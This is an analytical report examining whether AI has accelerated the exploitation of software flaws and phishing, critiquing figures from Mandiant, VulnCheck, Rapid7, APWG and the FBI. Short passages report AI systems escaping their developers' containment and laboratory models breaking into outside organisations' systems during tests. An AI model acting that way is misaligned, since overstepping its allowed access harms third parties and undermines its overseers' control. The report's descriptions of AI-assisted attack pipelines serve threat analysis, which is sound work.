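Qualys compiled 52 exploited flaws with known dates and measured the time from disclosure to exploitation. Attackers were using one flaw in the Windows kernel 182 days before disclosure, one in the file-compression program WinRAR 110 days before, two in Microsoft's mail server 85 days before and one in Fortinet's firewall software 60 days before. Those five flaws lower the mean by ten days. Qualys chose the 52 because their records were complete, and it warns that this may favour high-profile cases.

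The Windows flaw has a 2024 identifier. If it is among the 112 flaws behind Google's figure for 2024, leaving it out changes the mean from minus 1 to about plus 0.6. The sign of this widely quoted number may therefore depend on one flaw and on how far back investigators traced its first use. When investigators trace first use further back, the mean becomes more negative even if attackers have not changed their behavior.

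A median avoids this problem, because it makes no difference to VulnCheck's figure whether an attack came one day or 182 days before publication.

### A younger pool of flaws

VulnCheck's median has a different weakness. It can fall because CNAs publish more flaws, even if attackers are no faster and each flaw is no more likely to be exploited. Suppose that out of every 10,000 published flaws, attackers begin to exploit 40 in the first year, 20 in each of the next three years and none after that. If CNAs publish 10,000 flaws every year, attackers start on 100 flaws a year, and the median age of those flaws is 18 months. If CNAs then publish 20,000 in one year and the risk per flaw stays the same, attackers start on 140 flaws that year, 80 of them new, and the median age drops to about ten and a half months.

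CNAs published 48 per cent more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, so this effect could well have contributed to the fall from 120 to 80 days. VulnCheck breaks the delays down by length, and its counts for 2025 and 2026 show where the median moved:

| First exploitation after CVE publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
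| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| 2 to 4 years | 117 (13.2%) | 37 (7.5%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (12.6%) | 55 (11.1%) |

The share of flaws that attackers had used within 31 days of publication barely changed, from 38.0 per cent in 2025 to 38.6 per cent in 2026. The median fell because flaws more than a year old dropped from 36 to 30 per cent of the list, and nearly all of that drop was in flaws two to four years old.

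A younger pool of CVEs should also have raised the share exploited within the first month. It did not, probably because the extra CVEs attracted so few attacks. The drop in older flaws may have another cause. The sources VulnCheck added in 2025, CrowdSec and VulnCheck's own decoy machines, could have picked up attacks on old flaws that had been going on for years. Each of these flaws would have entered the list as newly exploited, with a delay of years, which would have lengthened the 2025 median and made 2026 look fast by comparison.

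The fall in the share of flaws exploited by publication day is also hard to interpret. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 23.6 per cent for 2024, so the 2026 figure is a return to the earlier level and 2025 is the exception. Part of the fall may come from the CVEs that VulnCheck published itself, which covered 81 of the 884 flaws in 2025 and 34 of the 495 in the first half of 2026. When somebody requests a CVE number because they have seen an attack, the flaw has already been exploited by publication day. Even if that was true of every one of those flaws, leaving them out only narrows the gap between the two periods from 5.5 percentage points to 4.

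Vendors' disclosure habits also affect the figure. Operating system flaws were exploited fastest of any large category in 2025. VulnCheck says this is because companies such as Microsoft and Apple often announce an attack together with the fix.

### The 28.3 per cent error

VulnCheck found 256 flaws that attackers exploited within a day of disclosure in 2025. A widely repeated claim is that attackers exploit 28.3 per cent of all CVEs that quickly, which would be about 13,500 of the 47,801 CVEs that CNAs published that year.

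The figure of 28.3 per cent is plausible as a share of the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, but the claim applies it to all newly published flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers had already used 23.6 per cent of known exploited flaws by publication day in 2024, and 29.0 per cent in 2025. The chance that attackers would use any given newly published flaw was about 0.5 per cent in 2025, so the claim overstates the danger roughly fifty-fold.

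VulnCheck's figure is a share of "KEVs", or known exploited vulnerabilities, but AlgeriaTech mistakenly applies it to all flaws, writing that "more than a quarter of vulnerabilities" are weaponised on the day of their announcement. The phrase "within a day" also suggests that attackers read the announcement and raced to use it, but VulnCheck's category includes every flaw they were already exploiting before then.

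AlgeriaTech also states that the mean time-to-exploit fell from more than 700 days to 44 days by 2025, and gives Mandiant's figure of minus 7 days for the same year. The two 2025 figures cannot both be the average for the same set of flaws. A mean of 700 days is possible only if the sample includes many flaws that attackers first exploited years after disclosure, and Mandiant's recent samples exclude nearly all of those.

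Pernet reports that attackers exploited 5 per cent of the 41 n-days from 2023 within a day of the patch, while CPO Magazine gives 12 per cent. Five of 41 is 12 per cent, so Pernet probably gave the count as a percentage.

xm4ch1ne's chart of Mandiant's series makes the same kind of mistake. xm4ch1ne takes a negative value to mean that the median flaw was attacked before its patch, but the values are means, and the median had been below zero since the start of the series. xm4ch1ne also compares the series with the 48 to 76 days that organisations take to fix serious flaws in web applications, and concludes that attackers have had the advantage since about 2020. But Mandiant's series covers only the hundred or so flaws a year that attackers used, while the repair times cover serious flaws in general, most of which nobody attacks. The chart's value of minus 10 for 2026 is a projection.

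### What sped attackers up before AI could

Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by the 2023 edition. Almost half of the total drop had occurred by the 2021–22 edition, and nearly all the flaws in that edition became public before ChatGPT's release. Models available in 2023 could help someone write code, but they could not work through a patch and build an attack on their own. The 12-day drop since then is too small to support much of a conclusion, because one flaw can easily move the average.

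According to Pernet, Mandiant's analysts thought the share of zero-days probably grew in 2023 because attackers used more of them and defenders detected more. The larger share accounts for part of that year's drop in the mean time to exploitation, so some of the drop may come from better detection of exploitation that was already happening.

Attackers' choice of targets also changed. Of the 90 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025, 43 were in enterprise technology, the highest number and share on record. Espionage groups have turned to "edge" devices, such as routers and the gateways that staff use to reach a company's network from outside, because security software usually can't run on them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes one backdoor that stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days. An intrusion that goes unnoticed for that long produces a strongly negative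 delay if the date of first exploitation is ever found, but often it won't be, because many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days.

Sharing exploit code sped up attacks long before AI could write such code. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws from 2018 and 2019 that hackers attacked within two days after exploit or proof-of-concept code was published. Groups also picked up each other's methods. North Korean hackers used an Adobe Flash Player flaw as a zero-day from September 2017, a Russian group was using it within eight days of disclosure, and criminals followed within about a month.

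Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports Mandiant's finding that 72 per cent of the 2023 flaws with public exploit or proof-of-concept code had no known exploitation. Two cases from that year show that the difficulty of exploiting a flaw also matters. Attacks on an easily exploited flaw in a WordPress payments plugin began a day after someone published a reliable exploit, and reached 1.3 million in a single day. Demonstration code for a flaw in Fortinet's firewall software appeared within two days of disclosure, but the first known attack came four months later because the flaw was hard to exploit on a well-protected system.

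Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that the median time between a break-in by one group and the hand-over of access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Criminal specialisation gets much of the credit for faster exploitation, mostly because of this figure, but the hand-over happens after the break-in and so is not part of time-to-exploit. Specialisation may still have helped indirectly, since a group that only has to get in can concentrate on new flaws. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

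### What the 2026 figures add

VulnCheck's count for 1 to 31 days is the figure that changed as one would expect if AI were helping attackers work from published patches. Attackers began using 80 flaws in that window in all of 2025, and 75 in the first six months of 2026. That is a rise from about one in 600 published CVEs to one in 465. Google's count of n-days also rose, which is consistent with the same explanation.

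The evidence is weaker than it looks. A change of that size in the rate per CVE could just about be due to chance. The dates also depend on when a CNA publishes the record. A flaw first attacked on a Tuesday belongs in the first row of VulnCheck's table if its CVE appears on Wednesday, but in the second if the CVE appeared on Monday. Earlier publication would therefore move flaws from the first row to the second without changing the rows' combined share, which did stay at 38 to 39 per cent. VulnCheck's data also end in June, less than three months after the Mythos Preview announcement.

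CISA also seems to be adding exploited flaws to its catalogue sooner. AI OSINT's *U.S. exploited-vulnerability list is moving faster on new CVEs in 2026* (2026) compared the additions from 1 January to 5 March in 2025 and 2026, and found that the median gap between a CVE's publication and its listing fell from 36.5 days to 13. That gap depends on the agency's staff and evidence as well as on the attackers. The samples are also small, with 27 of 47 flaws listed within 30 days of publication in 2026 and 24 of 50 in 2025.

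Rapid7's figures extend into the autumn but are also based on few cases. If the 71 per cent refers to its 43 newly exploited flaws, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 57 to 85 per cent. The share was already 56 per cent in 2022, with a median delay of one day, according to Rapid7 (2023). That report covered 50 notable flaws that the company selected, so the two shares are not strictly comparable. It also implies shares of about 30 per cent for 2020 and 50 per cent for 2021, which places the largest jump between those two years, well before generative AI.

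Rapid7's average of three days also depends on which flaws it includes. A single two-year-old flaw would add 17 days to a mean across 43 flaws, and 30 per cent of VulnCheck's list for early 2026 was more than a year old. Rapid7 must be leaving such cases out or offsetting them with long negative delays. Christiaan Beek, who heads Rapid7's intelligence work, said that the explosion in AI-driven discovery is real but that the matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized".

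AI may have shortened some delays in 2026, most plausibly for n-days in the first month, but the effect in the published series is small enough that reporting changes or chance could explain it. A larger effect would more likely appear among flaws that are hard to exploit, because attackers already exploit the easy ones within days. If models can do the skilled part of the work, delays like the four months for the Fortinet flaw should shrink first. None of the three companies' headline figures separates hard flaws from easy ones.

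## Documented use of AI by attackers

Counts of exploited flaws cannot show whether a particular attacker used AI. Investigators can sometimes tell if they obtain the attacker's code, server or conversations with a model, but they have published few such cases. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* lists seven confirmed incidents between November 2025 and August 2026 in which AI systems acted wholly or partly on their own. The list includes systems that escaped their developers' containment as well as ones that attackers deployed. Many more attackers use models as assistants, which is harder to detect.

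### A zero-day built with AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 11 May 2026, describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Google's analysts found the exploit in a script connected with a mass attack that criminals were planning together. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web browser, and it let an attacker who already had a valid username and password skip two-factor authentication (a second check after the password, such as a code from a phone).

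Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used a model to help find the flaw and write the exploit, though the company does not think it was Google's own Gemini. Its main evidence is the script, which had a textbook layout, long explanatory notes, detailed help menus and a made-up CVSS score. Google also cites the type of flaw, an exception written by the tool's developers that contradicted the rule the code was meant to enforce. Automated testing tools tend to miss such errors because they mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, while a language model can compare the code with what its developers seem to have intended.

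The notes and the invented score are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Human researchers find logic errors too, so the type of flaw is only slight evidence that a model found it.

Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) says instead that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with its use. Neither account reports a victim, and the tool's maker has since released a patch. The case is evidence that criminals could obtain a zero-day with AI's help by the spring of 2026, but if nobody used the flaw in an attack, it would not add to any count of exploited vulnerabilities.

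### Turning patches into attacks

Google's May report also describes work on flaws that were already public. APT45, a North Korean hacking group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check whether proof-of-concept exploits worked. Google judged that managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. The prompts show what the group was preparing, but not how many attacks followed.

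To explain the rise in exploited n-days, Google's analysts wrote in September that "it is possible" attackers find it "more accessible or efficient" to have AI tools analyse patches, disclosures and proof-of-concept code than to look for new zero-days. Greig quotes this passage. Google Threat Intelligence Group is more confident in the summary of the same study, where it states that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation.

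Google measured the number of exploited flaws, and attackers' use of AI is an inference from that number. AI could also raise the number of n-days without any attacker using it, because defenders use models to find flaws, vendors patch them, and attackers then have more patches to study by the old methods.

Direct evidence came on 16 November. Google had found an exposed server running a system it calls exploit_agent, which links several language models. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop". Two months earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets,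 according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

The server also held data stolen from victims, so this was probably not a research project. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google described the operators as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, and did not name a group or a state.

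This operator's use of AI is now more than a possibility, but how much damage the system did is less clear. The same server held password-guessing scripts, which may account for some of the stolen data, and a configuration file contained a comment describing the system as a "pilot". A person also had to set up the system and supply the keys for access to the models.

An attack on PaperCut print-management servers shows how the published figures can miss an effect of AI. Attackers exploited two PaperCut flaws as zero-days in late August. Riley reports that security researchers, including the company Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. GreyNoise, which monitors attack traffic across the internet, tracked a new campaign that hit hundreds of organisations four days after disclosure. Analysts believe its operators built their exploits with language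 models.

That campaign would have barely changed the statistics, however many victims it had, because attackers had already exploited both flaws before their disclosure.

In other cases AI did only part of the work. Deepwatch, a security company, described a campaign in August 2026 in which the attacker exploited targets manually after automated reconnaissance. An attack can also rely on AI throughout without appearing in figures on software flaws. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. Credential theft does not add a CVE to any list unless the thief exploited one.

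### The BeyondTrust flaw

CVE-2026-1731 is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, which technicians use to control other people's computers. The flaw let an attacker run commands without logging in. An AI research agent from Hacktron AI found it on its own. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more within seven days. The attackers gained higher privileges, stole data and installed malicious software, including programs that mine cryptocurrency.

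The case shows that an AI agent can find a flaw that several groups of attackers want to use at the same time. CISA warned about the flaw in February, two months before the Mythos Preview announcement, so finding it did not require the strongest models of 2026.

Google's account does not show that the attackers used AI. It describes when the attacks came and what the attackers did after breaking in, which are the same whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. Four days was not unusually fast either, since attackers exploited 29 per cent of the n-days in Mandiant's 2018–19 sample within a week of the patch. Remote-access software was already a favourite target, and if one person had published a working exploit, the other groups could have copied it.

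It is also unclear whether the discovery made customers safer. Disclosure helped if an attacker would soon have found the flaw anyway, because customers received a patch. But if nobody else would have found it for years, disclosure exposed customers who were slow to install the patch to attacks they would not otherwise have faced. One case cannot settle this, especially one that Google chose as an example. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI.

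### How many attacks involve AI

Rapid7 is the only one of these sources that gives a rate for attacks as a whole. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in 8 per cent of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. The previous year's edition of Rapid7's report drew on the company's incident-response work, its monitoring of customers' networks and its vulnerability research (Rapid7, 2025). If the 2026 edition used the same sources, the 8 per cent is probably the share of cases in which Rapid7's staff found signs of AI. "Appeared" could cover anything from a fraudulent email written by a model to an attack carried out by an AI agent.

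The share of incidents in which investigators observe AI is the true share multiplied by the chance that they recognise AI when attackers have used it. Nobody has measured that chance. If it is nine in ten, an observed 8 per cent means that attackers used AI in about 9 per cent of incidents. If it is one in five, the true share is 40 per cent. Google's researchers said in September that they could assume all threat actors were using AI in some capacity, which is compatible with Rapid7's figure if investigators recognise AI about one time in twelve.

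For Verizon's 2026 breach report, Verizon and Anthropic analysed 793 attackers whom Anthropic had caught misusing Claude over 11 months. They matched each attacker's requests to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and TechTarget reports that some used 40 or 50.

Most of that help was with familiar methods. theCUBE Research reports that fewer than 2.5 per cent of observations of AI-assisted malware development involved techniques with few earlier examples. Phishing made up 44 per cent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network. Attackers who use AI to speed up common methods would add few unusual exploits to the public lists.

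Anthropic published a fuller analysis covering 12 months, to March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, counted what 832 banned accounts had used Claude for:

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Weakening security software | 55% |
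| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Attackers used Claude much more to prepare tools than to move through a victim's network, so much of the AI's contribution came at a stage that the victim cannot see. In one exception, which Anthropic made public in November 2025, an espionage group used Claude to carry out large parts of its attacks and broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

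Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, which adds together the threat the attacker poses, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The score does not measure whether attacks succeeded. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, so attackers did not ask for help with a wider range of tasks.

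Neither analysis can show what share of attackers use AI, because every account in the data had used it. The data also leave out attackers Anthropic did not catch, those who used other companies' models and those who ran a model on their own computers. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so busier attackers may be overrepresented. The data end in March 2026, before the Mythos Preview announcement.

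eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* gives 31 per cent as the share of breaches that began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, with or without AI. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* presents this widely seen figure as the share of recent breaches in which AI helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities.

### Why AI use often leaves no trace

When a person sends an exploit to a server, the server's logs record the same request whether the person or a model wrote it. The model ran earlier, on the attacker's computer or a model provider's service, and the victim's investigators usually have access to neither.

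ARTEX uses language models to probe networks for weaknesses and carry out attacks. Its developer made it for security testing, but the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) explains that ARTEX runs on the attacker's own server, so investigators won't find the program on the victim's machine. They have to infer its use from behaviour, such as login attempts exactly one second apart.

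Researchers counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, and 7,596 of these first appeared after the developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October. New panels rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. This is strong evidence that the tool spread quickly, but it does not show how many attacks took place. Many of the panels belong to security researchers and professional testers, a panel that moves to a new address is counted twice, and hidden panels are not counted.

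Model providers can see more of attackers' AI use than victims can, because they can read the prompts, but each provider sees only its own customers. The exploit_agent system used models from several providers as well as models on the operator's own machines. Each provider might therefore see a few harmless-looking requests about code, and nobody outside the operation would see what the local models did.

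The cases that investigators recognise are probably also the clumsier ones. Google's analysts wrote that today's attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and traces in code that make them easier to catch. The analysts expect the frameworks to become stealthier. If they do, the share of incidents with visible signs of AI could fall even as attackers use AI more. The zero-day that Google described in May would have been harder to link to AI if the criminals had deleted the script's explanatory notes.

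Investigators can also overstate the significance of the signs of AI use they find. Programmers of all kinds now use models, so AI-style comments in a malicious script may show only that its author used a common tool. The attacker might have written the same script without a model by spending another hour on it.

### Public exploit code

Public exploit code is easier to count than attackers' use of AI, but its growth is an unreliable measure of that use. VulnCheck counted 14,400 exploits for 2025 flaws, but AI-generated code that often does not work inflated the growth. In October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the patches for two PHP flaws. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

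VulnCheck's researchers review public exploit code before adding it to their database. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that they had examined more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. At that pace the total for the year would be about 28,500, roughly 40 per cent more than in 2025. Published CVEs rose by 85 per cent over the first eight months, so exploit code grew more slowly than the number of flaws, even though AI had made it easier to produce. The count may have been limited by how much the researchers could review.

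The researchers accepted about 51 per cent of the GitHub repositories (project folders) they reviewed in recent years, but about 45 per cent in 2026. They most often rejected a repository because it contained no exploit. Some of these were empty placeholders, some only checked whether a system had the flaw, and many were AI-written summaries. The next most common reason was that the exploit was an AI-generated fake, which looked plausible but did not work. A raw count for 2026 would therefore include more unusable repositories than usable ones.

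GitHub supplies only 14 to 20 per cent of the exploit code that VulnCheck tracks, so these acceptance rates may not apply to code from other sources. VulnCheck began recording its reasons for rejection only after a flood of poor AI-generated material in 2025, so there is no earlier baseline for fake exploits. It also sells vetted exploit data, so it benefits if people distrust unvetted data.

The poor-quality code can still distort other figures. Peterson notes that many commercial products treat any exploit repository on GitHub as a sign of risk, without checking whether the code works. An empty repository could therefore raise a flaw's priority without helping any attacker.

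Most of the 2023 flaws in Mandiant's data that had public exploit code had no known exploitation, so working code does not prove that an attack took place. More fake exploits in later years would raise the share of such flaws with no known exploitation, even if attackers used the working exploits just as often.

### Break-ins during the laboratories' own tests

In 2026, AI laboratories' own models also broke into outside systems during tests. Otto mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer, apparently without aiming at specific targets. Google said in September that Gemini had breached three companies during a security test, and Anthropic disclosed four incidents. In Anthropic's cases, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These incidents are evidence that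 models can get into real organisations' systems, but not of criminal use, since no criminal directed the models. They are also an imperfect guide to what criminals can do with the same companies' public models, because Anthropic, for example, now blocks some prohibited requests on its most capable models as they arrive.

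## Phishing and other deception

Phishing statistics measure at least four things: the number of attacks, the share of break-ins that start with phishing, the money that victims lose, and the share of malicious email that AI wrote. These measures have moved in different directions since 2022.

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts phishing attacks, most recently in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). Mandiant estimates how the break-ins it investigates began. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) totals the losses people reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The table also draws on earlier reports from all three organizations.

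| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing attacks reported | 4.7 million | almost 5 million | 3.76 million | 3.8 million | 2.04 million to June |
| Break-ins that began with a phishing email | 22% | 17% | 14% | 6% | – |
| Losses from all internet crime | $10.3bn | $12.5bn | $16.6bn | $20.9bn | – |
| Losses from phishing and spoofing | $160m | $19m | $70m | $216m | – |

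Mandiant's shares for 2022 and 2023 cover all phishing and do not separate out email. Spoofing means faking a phone number, email address or website. The table omits the share of email written by AI because no source has measured it the same way every year.

### The number of attacks

APWG collects phishing emails that the public forwards and links that its members submit. It counts all the links that lead to one phishing website as a single attack, even if a gang has sent out thousands of them. A criminal who uses a language model to write ten times as many emails for the same site does not raise the count. AI would raise it only if it helped criminals put up more sites.

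The worst quarter on record for phishing was the first of 2023, with 1,624,144 attacks. That was either 20 or 83 per cent more than in the previous quarter, depending on the APWG report. APWG's *Phishing Attacks Continue to Shatter Records Through End of 2022* gives 1,350,037 attacks for the last quarter of 2022, while its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2023* (2023) gives 888,585. This uncertainty about the size of the increase weakens the case for attributing it to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month before the record quarter began.

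The rise did not last. Phishing fell in the second quarter of 2023, partly because Freenom, a company that gave away domain names, had stopped registering them in January, according to APWG. By the last quarter the count had fallen to 1,077,501. Annual totals have since been flat, at 3.76 million in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026).

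The 2026 figures are more ambiguous. APWG counted 971,181 phishing attacks in the first quarter and 1,069,681 in the second, which was still 5 per cent below the second quarter of 2025. June's total of 425,808 was the highest for any month since April 2023 and came two months after the Mythos Preview announcement, but one high month isn't a break in the trend.

A separate count, in the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026), does show a steep rise in phishing reports, from 1,536,540 in February–April to 2,198,814 in May–July. Several reports can describe one attack, so this series can grow much faster than the number of phishing sites. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) also describes a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of the third quarter. Something may have changed in the summer of 2026, but none of these counts shows what.

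If AI were causing the rise in phishing, one would expect the largest increases outside the English-speaking world, where clumsy translations used to expose criminals. The evidence is mixed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* that detections by the email-security company Proofpoint rose 4.5-fold in Europe in a year and 1.5-fold worldwide. This is consistent with AI being a cause, but a security company's detections also grow when it wins customers or improves its filters. In Japan, where the language was once a major barrier to foreign criminals, monthly phishing reports fell for three months in a row before rising to 82,338 in August (Security NEXT's *フィッシング攻撃の報告数が増加* (2026)). The number of malicious links in those reports fell by 8 per cent in the same month.

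Changes in reporting can easily be larger than any effect of AI. APWG also counts email campaigns, which it identifies by their subject lines. This count fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then recovered to 83,951 in the second. APWG explains that some mail systems now recognise phishing emails as harmful and stop users from forwarding them to it. Better filters can therefore make phishing look rarer than it is.

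Individual criminal businesses can also affect the figures. Many phishers rent a kit, a ready-made package of fake login pages and hosting, so they need no skill in writing or programming. When police shut down the rental service LabHost in April 2024, Europol linked it to at least 40,000 phishing domains and about 10,000 users. Such kits predate ChatGPT, and they reduce the skill phishing requires, as people expect AI to do.

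In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. The security company Fortra, an APWG member, saw attempts to obtain wire transfers this way rise by 136 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and 88 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. It attributes much of the growth to a group called Scripted Sparrow, which sends up to 6 million emails a month with fake invoices for executive coaching. Each includes a forged email exchange that makes it look as if an executive approved the expense. The group could produce these exchanges with the help of a language model or from a template.

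Criminals have also moved to channels that a count of emails and websites covers poorly:

- Text messages. Crane Authentication, another APWG member, detected 40 per cent more phishing by text in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, after quarterly growth of 30 to 40 per cent in 2025.
- Phone calls. Crane's count of voice phishing rose by 20 per cent in the same quarter. A call needs no website at all.
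- QR codes, which take the victim's phone to a malicious site. The email-security company Mimecast found 716,306 malicious codes in the third quarter of 2025 (APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Reports*) and 655,673 in the fourth, and Microsoft reports a further decline in the third quarter of 2026.
- Fake error prompts. IANS's *Microsoft accounts for 33 pc of brand phishing attacks in Q3* (2026) describes campaigns that persuade people to run commands or install remote-access software on their own computers.

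Texts and calls bypass email filters, so attackers had an obvious reason to move to them that has nothing to do with AI. Because of that move, deception could have risen even if the total number of phishing sites stayed flat.

### How break-ins begin

Among intrusions where Mandiant could identify how the attacker got in, the share that began with a phishing email fell from 14 per cent in 2024 to 6 per cent in 2025. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim on the phone, reached 11 per cent in 2025 and became the second most common way in, after exploited flaws.

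In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), phishing accounted for 16 per cent of breaches, the same share as in the 2025 edition. The report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025, using data from almost a hundred organisations. Verizon separately counts pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to win the victim's trust, at 6 per cent, and much of it happens by phone.

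Phishing is still the most common way attackers get into the systems of Cisco Talos's clients. Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026) reports that it had returned to first place early in the year. According to Johnson (2026), in *IR trends Q3 2026*, phishing appeared in over half of Talos's cases in the second quarter and slightly more than a third in the next. Such a large drop within three months suggests that these shares depend heavily on which clients happened to call Talos.

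The three companies' figures are closer than they look. Mandiant's email and voice phishing add up to 17 per cent for 2025, and Verizon's phishing and pretexting add up to 22 per cent. Mandiant's email share was 14 per cent in 2024. Deception was probably about as common a way for attackers to get in as before, and the fall in Mandiant's figures was in email phishing.

That fall is too large to be explained only by growth in other kinds of break-in. If Mandiant's clients had suffered 14 email break-ins in both years, total cases would have had to grow from 100 to 233 for the share to fall from 14 to 6 per cent.

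However, the way intrusions are classified could explain some of the fall. "Prior compromise", in which one group inherits a break-in from another, accounted for 10 per cent of intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data and 30 per cent of those involving ransomware, up from 15 per cent in 2024. Kutscher explains that the first group often gets in through malicious advertisements or ClickFix, a trick in which a fake error message tells the user to paste in a command. Mandiant may then count the second group's intrusion as a prior compromise even though it started with somebody being fooled.

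### Filters, human callers and AI voices

Kutscher attributes the fall in email phishing to better automated controls, and the rise of voice phishing to attackers adapting to them. This is plausible, because email filters can't intercept phone calls, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Filters improved for everyone, yet the phishing share in Verizon's data did not change.

Human callers are a good explanation for the voice phishing figure. Help Net Security names two groups that Mandiant tracked in 2025. UNC3944, which overlaps with Scattered Spider, phoned companies' help desks, pretended to be employees and asked for new passwords and changes to their multi-factor authentication. UNC6040 phoned employees and persuaded them to hand over their credentials or approve a malicious version of a business application. Both methods get around multi-factor authentication and are better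 suited to a live conversation than to email.

Cloned voices would add little to calls like these. A help-desk worker at a large company rarely knows what a given employee sounds like, so the caller only has to be plausible. Staff would not recognise a help-desk worker's voice either, and in the Talos cases from the third quarter of 2026, criminals posed as the IT help desk and persuaded staff to let them in through ordinary remote-management software.

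AI can conduct such calls. In 2024 researchers built ViKing, an automated caller made from a language model and speech software, and tested it on 240 people playing company employees. It got sensitive information out of 52 per cent of them, and out of a third of those the researchers had explicitly warned about phone scams. The information was invented, so people with real secrets might be more careful.

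The FBI's data contain one rough indicator of voice cloning. Victims reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble. That is about 0.02 per cent of all reported losses, but the figure excludes victims who never suspected a clone.

Mandiant does not attribute the 2025 change to AI voices, and human callers and better filters are enough to explain it. The evidence against AI voices is not strong, though, because victims rarely record the calls for investigators to examine. AI voices may well matter more in 2026.

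### Money lost

Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, which is the kind of growth that people often attribute to AI. But they had grown faster before ChatGPT:

| Year | Reported losses | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2bn | – |
| 2021 | $6.9bn | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3bn | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5bn | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6bn | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9bn | 26% |

Half of the increase since 2023 came from investment fraud, which rose from $4.6 billion to $8.6 billion. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams, the largest part of that category, to organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work for them. This business predates generative AI, though the tools could make each worker more productive.

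The "phishing/spoofing" category accounts for only 1 per cent of all losses. Complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while losses rose more than elevenfold, from $19 million to $216 million. The 2023 loss was unusually low, however, as the FBI's earlier figures put the 2022 loss at $160 million. Losses have risen about 35 per cent since 2022, so the elevenfold rise does not by itself show that AI has made each attack far more lucrative.

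The ages of the victims also suggest a change in how people file complaints or how the FBI sorts them. People aged 60 or over filed only 2,856 phishing complaints in 2023, about 1 per cent of the total, but 48,064 in 2025, a quarter of the total. A change in whom phishers target is very unlikely to explain so large a shift in two years.

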